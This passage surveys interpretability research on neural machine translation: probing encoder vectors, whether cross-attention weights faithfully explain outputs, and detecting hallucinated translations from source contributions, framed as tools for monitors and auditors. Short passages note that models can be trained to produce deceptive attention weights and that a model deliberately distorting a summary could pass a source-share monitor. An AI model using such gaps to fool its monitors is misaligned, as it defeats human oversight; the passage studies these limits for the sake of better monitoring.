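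The effect of the bridge's width is clearest in *A Systematic Study of Inner-Attention-Based Sentence Representations in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Vázquez, Raganato and colleagues, 2020). It tested bridges with 1 to 50 heads on proceedings of the European Parliament. Each head contributes a vector of 512 numbers. The results for English to German were as follows:

| Heads | Numbers crossing the bridge | BLEU | Classification accuracy | Similarity score |
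|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 15.04 | 71.7% | 0.61 |
| 10 | 5,120 | 20.25 | 72.0% | 0.58 |
| 25 | 12,800 | 21.26 | 72.8% | 0.56 |
| 50 | 25,600 | 21.87 | 72.7% | 0.53 |
| No bridge | 512 per token | 22.72 | | |

When the bridge had many heads, the remaining loss in translation quality came entirely from sentences longer than 45 words. This is consistent with the bridge's fixed size, since a bridge with 50 heads is narrower than an ordinary encoder's output only when the sentence has more than 50 tokens.

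The last two columns show opposite effects of narrowing the bridge on how easily meaning can be read. For classification, the group trained a probe on the sentence vectors, and it did slightly better with more heads, contrary to what Cífka and Bojar had found. For most of the similarity tasks, the group measured the angle between two sentence vectors without training a probe, then checked whether small angles matched human judgments that the sentences were alike. Fewer heads gave better results on these tasks. How easily meaning can be read from an interface thus depends on the method used to read it, as the theory of usable information would predict.

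Cífka and Bojar joined the heads end to end into one long vector, while Vázquez and colleagues averaged them. Averaging discards which head carried which part of the sentence, so it may have removed the problem with paraphrases. The groups also used different languages and amounts of data, and neither study isolates the cause.

Later results for the bridge were discouraging. *I Have an Attention Bridge to Sell You* (Mickus, Vázquez and Attieh, 2024) compared six designs with the same data and computing budget. After training on all 30 directions between six languages, a system with a 50-head bridge scored 26.4 BLEU, compared with 28.2 for a single model that shared all its parameters across languages. If the bridge had produced a language-independent representation, it should have helped most on pairs missing from training. With English as the only link between languages, the bridge system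 scored 11.8 on those pairs, a system with separate encoders and decoders but no bridge scored 11.7, and the fully shared model scored 17.6.

### Present, readable and used

A model does not necessarily use everything a probe can read in its vectors, and some translation results suggest this. Cífka and Bojar's worst translation system had some of the more readable sentence vectors. According to Xu and colleagues, Bisazza and Tump (2018) found no correlation between how accurately an encoder captured the grammar of source words and how well the system translated.

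A high score can also come from the probe itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a control task in which each word in the vocabulary gets an arbitrary label, so that "bank" might always be a 7 and "closed" always a 3. Because the labels have no linguistic meaning, a probe can predict them only by memorizing which word has which label. The paper defines selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

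"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" reports that popular kinds of probes had low selectivity on ELMo, a recurrent language model. Selectivity is the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy at memorizing random labels assigned to words. Probes for parts of speech were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer but much more selective on its second. This makes the translation studies' layer comparisons harder to interpret, because they measured accuracy. The first layer may have scored higher partly because it preserves the identity of each word better, which makes memorizing easier.

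Xu and colleagues acknowledge this kind of criticism but argue that it affects their study less, because their probe adds only a linear map and a set of alignment weights to frozen parts of the model. Their test with a random encoder supports this argument, since the probe's accuracy rose by 8.5 points between the first and last layers of the trained encoder but did not rise in the random one.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measured both a probe's accuracy and the effort needed to reach it. Suppose two people both have a model's vectors, but only one has the labels and wants to send them to the other in as few bits as possible. If there are four equally likely labels to choose from, each label in the first batch takes two bits. Both people then train the same probe on that batch, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the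 next batch. A label to which the probe gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, so a label predicted confidently and correctly takes almost none. They retrain after each batch and add up the bits. If the vectors represent the property in a simple way, the probe learns it from few examples and the total is small. Two sets of vectors can lead to the same final accuracy with very different totals.

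Neither method tests whether the model uses the information. For that, a researcher has to change the vectors and observe the output. In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a linear probe for a property and then removed the direction it relied on. If *w* is that direction, scaled to length one, each vector *x* becomes

x′ = x − (w · x) w

Researchers removed the directions that a linear probe used to predict a property, repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could predict it, and then let the model continue from the altered vectors. Removing any direction does some damage, so they compared the results with those from removing the same number of random directions. In BERT, how well a probe could read a property did not predict how much removing that property worsened the model's word predictions.

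In the running example, an experimenter would remove whatever allows a probe to tell a financial "bank" from a riverbank, then check whether the decoder still outputs "banque". If it does, the decoder may be getting the meaning from elsewhere, such as the vector at "closed", or from a nonlinear trace that the procedure left behind. Elazar and colleagues experimented on BERT, so their result does not show which grammatical properties in translation encoders went unused, but it does mean that probing scores alone cannot determine this.

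The question matters most to auditors who want to know why a model did something and to engineers who hope to change its behaviour by editing what a probe has found.

The translation studies recovered grammar and some aspects of word meaning. They did not test for goals or intentions, and small translation models probably had little of either. Grammar is also unusually easy to probe for, because linguists largely agree on which words are verbs and software can tag millions of them. To probe for concealment, as researchers now do with large language models, an auditor first needs examples in which the model is certainly concealing something and similar examples in which it isn't. The probe would then have to outperform a classifier given only the prompt, or there would be no reason to look inside the encoder.

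## Whether cross-attention weights explain an output

Cross-attention weights look much easier to interpret than the encoder's vectors, because each weight is a single number attached to a known source word. In the running example, about four-fifths of the weight in one row is on "bank" just before the decoder writes "banque", which suggests that "bank" is the reason for "banque". If such inferences were reliable, a monitor could use the weights to trace every word of a translation or summary to its source without training a probe.

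### Attention as word alignment

Statistical translation systems relied on word alignments, which link each word of a translation to the source words it translates. Bahdanau and colleagues found that their attention weights formed plausible alignments, and other researchers soon tried using the weights to check translations. *Confidence through Attention* (2017) proposed judging a translation's quality from the attention weights, assuming that words without a clear alignment most likely indicate a bad translation.

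Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, compared the attention weights of six recurrent translation systems with word alignments from fast-align, a traditional alignment program. They measured how often the source word with the highest weight matched the fast-align alignment, and how much of the total weight fell on the aligned words.

| Translation direction | Highest weight on aligned word | Share of weight on aligned words |
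|---|---|---|
| English to German | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| German to English | 14.9% | 16.0% |
| English to Czech | 76.1% | 59.7% |
| Czech to English | 78.0% | 63.3% |
| English to Russian | 73.4% | 64.1% |
| Russian to English | 72.5% | 65.0% |

In an example from the German-to-English system, all the weights appeared to be off by one position. The system still translated well, and Koehn and Knowles knew of no intuitive explanation. They did point out that a recurrent encoder gives each word's vector information about the whole sentence, so the decoder could presumably get a word's meaning from the vector next to it.

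Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, compared two attention mechanisms against hand-made alignments of 508 German-English sentence pairs. The mechanism that also took the result of the previous attention step into account had an alignment error rate of 0.37, compared with 0.60 for the simpler mechanism and 0.31 for a traditional alignment program. It also translated better (27.18 BLEU against 23.85), which might suggest that good translation requires attention close to the hand-made alignments.

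The pattern did not hold for verbs. On average, 68% of the attention weight went to the aligned word when the output was a noun, but only 49% when it was a verb. Yet the better system predicted verbs more accurately than nouns. Much of the remaining weight for verbs went to adverbs (including negation), auxiliary verbs, subjects and objects, all of which can affect the choice or form of a verb. Spread-out attention is therefore not a reliable sign of a bad translation, although *Confidence through Attention* assumes it is. Ghader and Monz also warn that training attention to match alignments could make a model lose this useful context.

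Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, found that Transformers depart from alignments in another way, with cross-attention relying mainly on uninformative source tokens. The models use these tokens to regulate how much the source contributes to the next word relative to the words already written. Each row of weights must sum to one, so an attention head has to put its weight somewhere even when no source information is needed. Ferrando and Costa-jussà therefore consider cross-attention well suited to interpreting translation models, even though it aligns words badly.

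### Plausible and faithful explanations

Weights that match a word alignment give a plausible explanation, meaning one that makes sense to a person. Oversight requires a faithful explanation, meaning one that reflects what caused the output. The off-by-one weights in the German-to-English system look wrong, but they may correctly show which vectors the decoder used. Weights that look right may also have had little influence on the output.

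*Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar, 2021) follows Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines for separating faithfulness from plausibility. Under these guidelines, human judgments and hand-made alignments don't count as evidence of faithfulness, because they describe how a person would solve the task. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree, and no type of model has it automatically. Explanations of wrong outputs should be as faithful as explanations of correct ones, which matters to auditors because they often investigate wrong outputs.

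The alignment studies therefore leave the question of faithfulness largely open. Researchers test faithfulness by changing the attention weights, keeping the rest of the model fixed, and seeing whether the output changes.

### The debate over classifiers

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mostly tested models that sort texts into categories, such as positive and negative film reviews, or hospital notes of patients with and without diabetes. A recurrent encoder processed the text, a single attention layer took a weighted average of the encoder's vectors, and a small output layer made the prediction. They reasoned that if the attention weights explained the prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

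They used two other measures. One was the gradient, which is how strongly the prediction responds to a tiny change in the input at a word. The other was leave-one-out, which removes the word and records how much the prediction changes. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite order) / all pairs

For IMDB film reviews, the average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37, which means that both measures put roughly two-thirds of word pairs in the same order, compared with half by chance. For messages about baseball and hockey, τ was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. Gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed much better with each other than either did with attention.

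The recurrent encoder seems to have caused much of the problem. When Jain and Wallace replaced it with one that processes each word separately, τ for the film reviews rose to about 0.65. They suspected that recurrent encoders spread information from each word across many vectors, which would make it misleading to display a vector's weight over a single word.

"Attention is not Explanation" tested alternative weights by shuffling the original ones and by searching for weights that differed as much as possible while changing the prediction by no more than a small amount (0.01 for classification). In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was", but the predicted score was 0.01 with both. Randomly shuffling the weights for that review changed the score by a median of only 0.006. Changing the weights did change the prediction for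 notes that the model classified as showing diabetes, probably because a few telling words determined the classification.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked how many attention weights they had to remove before a classifier changed its decision. Their models assigned each text to one of five or ten classes. To remove weights, they set them to zero and rescaled the others to sum to one. Removing the highest weight usually left the decision unchanged. This was surprising because the models' final attention layer typically covered ten sentences or fewer, although it could happen if several sentences in a text pointed to the same topic.

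They then removed weights one at a time, from largest to smallest, and compared this order with one based on gradients, which measured how strongly the decision responded to each weight. If attention ranked importance well, no other order should regularly change the decision sooner. But in each of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order changed the decision sooner on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. In models without an encoder, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better.

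Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text after the model computed them, which does not show that any trained model would produce the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged that the model's attention layer might be unlikely to produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found it unsurprising that alternatives exist, because an average IMDB review has 179 tokens and a classifier that combines 179 contributions into one score can reach the same score in many ways. In their view, attention can provide one explanation of an output even if other explanations exist.

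"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the classifiers needed attention by training versions that gave every word equal weight. On one set of news articles, the F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms, with 1 as perfect) fell from 0.964 to 0.960. On the diabetes notes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Changing the attention weights of a model that hardly needs them proves little, so the paper left the two news datasets out of its later tests.

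Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained eight models that differed only in their random seeds, to see how much attention weights vary without any tampering. The weights varied widely on clinical notes for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those notes less impressive. They were surprisingly stable on short film-review sentences.

Next, Wiegreffe and Pinter took the attention weights from a trained recurrent model and fixed them in a simpler network that processes each word without its context. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help this network. The table gives F1 scores. The weights for the last row came from a model trained to have unusual attention weights.

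| Weights in the simple network | Diabetes | Anemia | Short reviews | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The adversarial model answers the objection to Jain and Wallace's method, because it produces its unusual weights itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained it to imitate the original model's predictions while moving its weights away from the original's. For each text, training minimized

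L = TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

Here ŷ and α are the predictions and attention weights of the adversarial model *a* and the original model *b*. TVD measures the difference between their predictions, KL measures the difference between their weights, and λ scales the KL term. On the IMDB reviews, one adversarial model had an F1 score of 0.906, about the same as the original's 0.902. Its weights differed from the original's by 0.405 on another measure, whose maximum is about 0.693.

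A model can therefore learn to make nearly the same decisions with quite different weights, although this is harder than Jain and Wallace's method made it appear. Results from the simple network show that ordinary weights tend to highlight words relevant to the task. An auditor needs to know whether the original model relied on those words, which is harder to establish. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their adversarial models should worry anyone who wants attention to provide a single faithful explanation, but they think it can still provide plausible ones.

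Most of these experiments used classifiers with one attention layer over a single text, whereas a transformer's decoder applies cross-attention in every layer, with new queries for each word. Jain and Wallace also tested question answering, which is somewhat closer to the decoder's case because the weights on a passage depend on the question. Agreement with gradients was weak there too (0.20 on news articles). Jain and Wallace left translation to future work. Serrano and Smith warned that their own test would be too crude for translation, since almost any change might alter a choice among thousands of words.

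### Changing the weights in translation systems

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, argue that attention works differently in translation than in single-text classifiers. In the classifiers, the weights depend only on the text, so attention acts as a gate that scales each word's vector up or down. In translation, the weights also depend on the decoder's current state.

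Their recurrent English–German system scored 31.3 BLEU on a dataset of image descriptions. Shuffling its attention weights lowered the score by 29.7 points, to 1.6. A system trained with equal weights from the start scored 10.4 points lower than the original, so it had partly learned to translate without attention. In a film-review classifier, shuffling lowered accuracy by only 5.1 points, from 90.7% to 85.6%. The group also shuffled weights in a transformer and found that cross-attention was one of the two places where this did the most damage, because it nearly stopped information from passing from the encoder to the decoder.

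Human annotators then judged whether the three words with the highest weights were relevant to the model's answer. They said yes for 84% of film reviews and 98.5% of samples from a question-answering task. After the researchers shuffled the weights, the film-review model was still right 84% of the time, while the question-answering model was right only 24% of the time.

Vashishth and colleagues conclude that attention is interpretable when a model needs it. Their evidence supports the weaker claim that the decoder needs the right weights to get the right information. Translation quality could collapse under shuffled weights even if the largest weight were often a poor guide to why the decoder produced a particular word. The BLEU scores also include knock-on errors, since each wrong word affects the words after it.

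Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, avoided knock-on errors by changing the weights for one output word at a time and leaving the rest of the translation as it was. In one example, a German-to-English system put most of its weight on "verfügbar" when it produced "accessible". The system still produced "accessible" when they gave "verfügbar" no weight and "alle" ("everyone") the most.

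The researchers tested the system on about 139,000 output tokens. They counted function words, such as "the" and "of", separately from content words, which carry most of the meaning.

| Change to the weights | Function words unchanged | Content words unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, with a different word on top | 33% | 6% |
| All equal | 53% | 11% |
| Highest weight removed | 52% | 15% |
| At least one of the above | 68% | 21% |
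| All set to zero | 9% | 0% |
| Only the top word kept | 71% | 83% |
| Highest weight kept, others equal | 86% | 86% |

Function words made up 68% of the output. Overall, then, about 53% of tokens stayed the same under at least one set of weights that implied a different explanation. The true figure is probably higher, because the group tried only a few alternatives. Function words depend more on the English already written, but the decoder still needs some information from the source. When all weights were set to zero, commas were the only function words that stayed the same.

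Attention weights are more reliable for content words, where the highest weight is often a fair guide to which vector the decoder needed. The system wrote the same word 83% of the time when it received only the vector with the highest weight, but just 21% of the time when it used contradictory weights. Some exceptions were probably parts of stock phrases that the decoder could complete by itself. For example, contradictory weights preserved "bit" 88% of the time, "course" 87% and "thank" 83%.

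Attention weights were least informative about when the model stops translating. Given contradictory weights, the model still produced the marker that ends a translation in 94% of cases, probably because some of its units track length. Stopping too early is a major cause of missing content in translations, and Moradi and colleagues advise against using attention to diagnose it. A monitor that uses attention to look for omissions in a summary could face the same problem.

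In their 2021 paper, Moradi and colleagues turned these tests into a faithfulness score, the share of output words that change under all three kinds of tampering. Ordinary recurrent systems scored 76% to 78% on content words and 32% to 33% on function words. They then trained the systems further with an added term that penalized the original word's probability when the weights were altered. This raised the scores to 89% for content words and 82% to 86% for function words. Translation quality did not fall, and in a separate comparison it improved by 0.7 BLEU for Czech to English and 0.4 for German to English. Training the systems to concentrate the weights on fewer words did not improve faithfulness.

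The systems had trained on the same kinds of tampering used to compute the score, which makes their higher scores less impressive. Some of the improvement carried over to kinds of tampering a system had not trained on. In the Czech-to-English system, training with shuffled weights alone raised the share of function words that changed under equal weights from 48% to 97%. But a decoder that responds to every change in its attention weights can still be hard to explain, because the weights do not describe what the vectors contain.

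All these systems had a single attention head. Moradi and colleagues expected attention weights to be less faithful in larger models, because a decoder that is better at guessing the next word depends less on attention. If they are right, the weights become less useful as decoders improve, unless developers train them to keep the weights faithful.

### Why the weights can mislead

An attention weight applies to an encoder vector, which already mixes information from several words. A weight of 0.81 on "bank" therefore cannot show whether "bank" or "closed" made the decoder choose "banque" over "rive". Serrano and Smith's experiments fit this account. They had to remove the fewest attention weights to change a classifier's decision when it had no encoder, more when the encoder mixed only nearby words, and the most when it mixed the whole text.

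The vectors that attention averages also differ in length. Kobayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore propose measuring ‖α f(x)‖, the length of a token's vector after the layer has transformed it and multiplied it by its weight α. Suppose one attention head gives "The" a weight of 0.8 and "bank" a weight of 0.2, and the transformed vectors have just two numbers each:

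| Token | Weight α | Vector f(x) | Length of f(x) | Contribution α f(x) | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.8 | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | (0.24, −0.32) | 0.4 |
| bank | 0.2 | (4, 3) | 5 | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.0 |

The head outputs the sum, (1.04, 0.28). "The" has four times the weight of "bank", but its contribution is less than half as long. A head can also take in very little by putting a large weight on a short vector, which might explain some of the weight that transformers place on uninformative tokens.

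Measuring the length of each contribution corrects the weights for one layer, but it doesn't establish the effect on the output, because later layers may respond only to certain directions. Suppose the choice between "banque" and "rive" depends on 0.6 times the first number minus 0.8 times the second. "The" then contributes 0.6 × 0.24 + 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.4, and "bank" contributes 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, so "bank" has no effect on this choice even though its contribution is longer.

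Finally, different weights can produce exactly the same output. A head in the original transformer returns 64 numbers, however many source tokens there are. Let v_j be the value vector of token *j*, and change its weight by d_j. The weights still sum to one and the head's output stays the same if

Σ_j d_j = 0 and Σ_j d_j v_j = 0

This makes 65 equations, one for the sum and one for each of the 64 numbers. A source of 100 tokens has 100 unknowns, so there are at least 35 independent ways to change the weights without changing the output. Softmax weights are always positive, so a small enough change keeps them valid. The later parts of the model would compute the same result. In short sentences, usually no change to the weights leaves the output exactly the same, but moving weight between tokens with similar value vectors still changes it very little.

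The model did use these weights to compute its average, but a display of them over source words leaves out much of what crosses the interface. A full transformer also has many heads, which may differ in how faithful they are, and a display that averages them can hide those differences.

### Measuring the effect of the input instead

Someone who asks why a model wrote "banque" usually wants to know which input words mattered. Saliency methods, such as gradients and leave-one-out, try to answer this directly by measuring how the whole model's output depends on each input word. Attention weights describe one intermediate step, so using them for this purpose requires assumptions about the layers before and after it. Serrano and Smith's results give saliency methods some support, although their gradients measured the importance of attention weights rather than input words.

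Saliency methods also have problems. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, which may differ from the effect of removing the word, and removing a word can produce a sentence unlike anything in training. Jain and Wallace did not treat either measure as the ground truth, and cautioned that both can be hard to interpret in nonlinear networks. Leave-one-out is also slow, since a forty-word source needs forty extra runs of the model. That is practical for an audit, but the weights may suit a monitor that checks every request better, because the model computes them anyway. Other methods follow each token's contribution through all the layers.

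The weights are still useful for finding some faults. Brauwers and Frasincar suggest checking whether a model focuses on parts of the data known to be wrong for the task, but they urge extreme care in drawing conclusions from attention. A check that finds no fault is weaker evidence than one that finds a fault, because developers can train a model to produce deceptive attention weights.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why language models sometimes use a word the prompt forbids, expresses similar caution. When the pressure to use the word was strong, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model used the word and 0.012 when it avoided it. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. A monitor could not have used these averages to predict whether the model would follow the instruction. The paper describes attention weights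 as a routing signal that does not directly indicate how a model uses the information it receives.

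## Detecting outputs that ignore the source

Attention weights are an unreliable guide to why a decoder chose a particular word. A simpler task for a monitor is to check whether the output depended on the source at all. Researchers have studied this mostly in translation, where systems occasionally produce a fluent sentence unrelated to the source.

### Hallucinated translations

One German-to-English system received a sentence inviting guests to move into their rooms, open the windows and marvel at the view. It translated this as "The staff were very friendly and helpful." Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, call this a fully detached hallucination, because none of its content comes from the source. A strongly detached hallucination keeps some of the source's content. For example, a complaint about the price of bus and underground tickets in Stockholm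 became a remark about a hotel in the centre of Stockholm. Oscillatory hallucinations repeat words or phrases for no reason.

Earlier studies found hallucinations in 0.2% to 2% of translations when the text resembled the training data. Hallucinations are hard for users to notice, since a reader who knows no German sees only a normal English sentence. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) traced both detached and oscillatory outputs to particular kinds of noise in the training data. But when Guerreiro and colleagues checked 44 different detached outputs, only four were exact copies of training sentences, although the others contained long fragments common in the training data.

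### Computing the source's share

If a decoder is hallucinating, the source should have a small share of the influence on each new word compared with the words already written (the target prefix). *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2020) measured this share with layer-wise relevance propagation.

The method starts from the score of the word the model is about to write and treats that score as one unit of relevance. It then works backwards through the network, dividing the relevance of each number among the inputs that produced it:

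R_i←j = R_j × z⁺_ij / Σ_k z⁺_kj

Here R_j is the relevance of number *j*, and z_ij is the amount that input *i* added to that number. The plus sign means that negative amounts count as zero. The formula leaves out a constant term. Suppose cross-attention added 3 to a number with a relevance of 0.2, an earlier French word added 1 and another input subtracted 2. Cross-attention then receives a relevance of 0.15, the French word 0.05 and the third input zero. The method uses a linear approximation for operations that don't have this additive form, such as the softmax.

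At every decoder layer, some relevance passes through cross-attention into the encoder, and the method traces it back to the source words. The rest ends up on the target prefix. The method conserves total relevance, so the source and target shares always sum to one.

Voita and colleagues applied this to English-to-French transformers. The source's share is 1 for the first word, because there is no prefix yet. It falls as the translation grows, and drops sharply at the marker that ends the sentence. When they replaced the prefix with the beginning of an unrelated French sentence, the source's share fell at every position, even if the false prefix was only one token long. Models trained on more data relied more on the source. So did models trained with a method that scores their own complete translations, which earlier work had found to reduce hallucinations.

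Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, proposed a cheaper method called ALTI+, which runs forwards. In each layer, the new vector at a position is a sum of parts, one from each input. ALTI+ measures how close each part is to the whole:

c_j = max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − T_j‖) / (the same quantity summed over all parts)

Here y is the layer's output, T_j is the part that came from input *j*, and ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose the decoder has written "La" and is about to write "banque". Its first layer outputs y = (6, 4), of which (2, 2) came from the source through cross-attention and (4, 2) from the prefix through the residual stream.

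| Part | T | ‖y − T‖ | 10 − ‖y − T‖ | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | (2, 2) | 6 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Target prefix | (4, 2) | 4 | 6 | 0.6 |

Now suppose that the second and last layer takes 0.3 directly from the source and 0.7 from the first layer's vectors, each of which already owes 0.4 to the source. The totals are:

source: 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58
target prefix: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42

If the layers had taken only 0.1 and 0.05 from the source, the source's total share would have been 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145, and the output would have looked like a hallucination.

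ALTI+ also tracks how the encoder mixes the source words. In one German-to-English model, only 41% of the encoder's output vector at a given position came from the word at that position. Tracking this mixing corrects one fault of raw attention weights but doesn't change the total of 0.58, because everything in the encoder's output comes from the source. The division between encoder and decoder therefore makes it simple to measure how much the source contributes overall.

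To test the method, Ferrando and colleagues provoked hallucinations by inserting a marker for an unknown word into the prefix. They counted a case as a hallucination if the translation's BLEU score fell from at least 20 to 3 or less. The model largely ignored the source in these cases. But these hallucinations were artificial, as were the false prefixes in the earlier study. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) criticizes the earlier study for this and examines hallucinations that models produce without interference.

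### Detecting natural hallucinations

Natural hallucinations are so rare that finding enough of them to study takes substantial work. Guerreiro and colleagues trained a small transformer on two-thirds of 5.8 million German–English sentence pairs and used it to translate the rest. They then selected 3,415 translations that detection methods had ranked as suspicious. Professional translators judged 2,048 of these correct and found lesser errors in 1,073 and hallucinations in 294. Of the hallucinations, 118 were fully detached, 90 strongly detached and 86 oscillatory.

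Existing methods of detecting hallucinations from cross-attention did not do well on this collection. Nearly all the translations in which the model put most of its attention on the source's end-of-sentence marker were correct, though some researchers had believed that this pattern indicated hallucination. Counting the source words that receive almost no attention worked better, but it found few hallucinations that could not also be detected from the model's confidence, which is the average log-probability it gave to the words it wrote. Computing this average requires no access to the encoder or to cross-attention.

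Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, built a better detector from cross-attention. They first average the attention that each source word receives over the whole translation, which gives a list of weights π that sums to one. They then measure how far π is from equal weights, where *n* is the number of source tokens:

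½ Σ_j |π_j − 1/n|

For "The bank closed early", attention weights of 0.15, 0.35, 0.3 and 0.2 give a distance of 0.15. Weights of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.9 give 0.65, which is suspicious because nearly all the attention went to one word.

If the distance is not extreme, the detector then compares the translation's attention weights with those from up to 1,000 good translations of similar length. For each one, it calculates how much weight would have to move, and how far along the sentence, to turn one set of weights into the other. The score is the average distance to the four most similar translations. The detector needs no examples of hallucinations, only stored weights from good translations.

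The group compared this detector with model confidence, ALTI+ and two external checkers, CometKiwi and LaBSE, which use only the source and the translation. CometKiwi was trained on human ratings of translation quality. LaBSE turns each sentence into a vector, and the angle between two vectors shows how similar the sentences are in meaning, even across languages. The second column gives the AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random other translation. The remaining columns give the share of other translations that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 90% of the hallucinations.

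| Detector | AUROC | False alarms, all types | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Oscillatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model confidence | 83.4% | 59.0% | 4.6% | 65.4% | 73.0% |
| ALTI+ | 84.3% | 66.3% | 2.2% | 89.4% | 76.7% |
| Cross-attention detector | 87.2% | 47.6% | 3.6% | 64.6% | 41.4% |
| CometKiwi (external) | 87.0% | 53.6% | 33.7% | 43.0% | 23.8% |
| LaBSE (external) | 91.7% | 26.9% | 0.5% | 28.9% | 50.3% |

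The source's share is an excellent signal when the whole translation is detached from the source, but a poor one otherwise. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022), the first paper to try ALTI+ on natural hallucinations, suggests that averaging the share across words may be the reason. In the invented example, a ten-word translation with seven normal words (0.58 each) and three hallucinated ones (0.145 each) would average about 0.45, which might not stand out. A monitor could look at individual words instead, but the source's share also varies from word to word in good translations.

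No detector in the table is ready to block translations by itself. Set to catch about 265 of the 294 hallucinations, the cross-attention detector would also flag nearly 1,500 of the 3,121 other translations, and LaBSE would flag about 840. False alarm rates should be lower on ordinary traffic, because this collection consists largely of translations that already looked suspicious. But hallucinations are also much rarer in ordinary traffic, so false alarms could still outnumber them.

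### Whether an external checker does as well

LaBSE had the best overall result without any access to the translation model. Dale and colleagues found the same. With the threshold set to catch 90% of fully detached hallucinations, 70% of LaBSE's flags were correct, compared with 67% for ALTI+ and 31% for model confidence. With the threshold set to catch 90% of all hallucinations, the figures fell to 26% for LaBSE, 13% for ALTI+ and 14% for model confidence.

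However, an external checker's accuracy depends on how well its training suits the task. An earlier version of CometKiwi had an AUROC of just 70%, probably because its training data contained few really bad translations. LaBSE learned from billions of sentences to pick the true translation out of several candidates, which is nearly the same task as spotting a detached translation. A checker with suitable training may not exist for a rare language, whereas the internal signals come with the translation model. They can also be quick to compute. The first, simpler step of the cross-attention detector scored all 3,415 translations in under half a second without a graphics processor, and the second step took about four minutes.

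A detector is more useful if the system can correct the translations it flags. Guerreiro and colleagues took 200 translations with low model confidence, generated ten alternatives for each by randomly switching off parts of the network, and chose the best alternative with an external quality checker. The proportion of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and hallucinations fell to about a third of their earlier number. Most hallucinations therefore seem to come from chance during generation rather than from sentences the model cannot translate. In a similar test by Dale and colleagues, choosing the alternative with the highest source share reduced hallucinations about as much as using the same quality checker, though LaBSE did slightly better than both.

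All these comparisons come from one small model and one language pair. The cross-attention study reports similar trends for Romanian and Nepali into English, but there hallucinations had to be inferred from general quality ratings. In *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) annotated hallucinations and omissions in 18 translation directions and found that conclusions from a single language pair largely failed to hold across them. The ranking of internal and external detectors could therefore change with the language pair.

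### Wrong outputs that do depend on the source

If a model translates "The bank closed early" as "La rive a fermé tôt", it has confused a financial bank with a riverbank, but "rive" depends on the source as much as "banque" would, so measuring the source's share gives no reason to flag the error. In Dale and colleagues' data, ordinary translation errors had nearly the same distribution of source shares as correct translations. Mistranslated names are another example of errors that depend on the source. Guerreiro and colleagues exclude them from their definition of hallucination because they are failed attempts to translate the source, although such errors can be serious for users.

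The extreme case is a translation that repeats the German sentence. The annotators counted this as fully detached, but the cross-attention detector misses it because the attention moves through the source word by word, as it would in a good translation. A program that compares the two strings would catch it easily.

A low share doesn't prove an error either. In a multilingual model, Ferrando and colleagues found much lower source shares when translating from English into Zulu or Xhosa than into French or Spanish. They suspect that the model partly loses track of the source in these languages, but say this needs more research. A threshold set on French would probably produce many more alarms on Zulu, regardless of translation quality.

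These limits matter for oversight beyond translation. A model would have to use a document to deliberately distort it in a summary, so the source's share could look normal. The measure detects a model that ignores its input, which is a much narrower problem than dishonesty.

### Finding omitted facts

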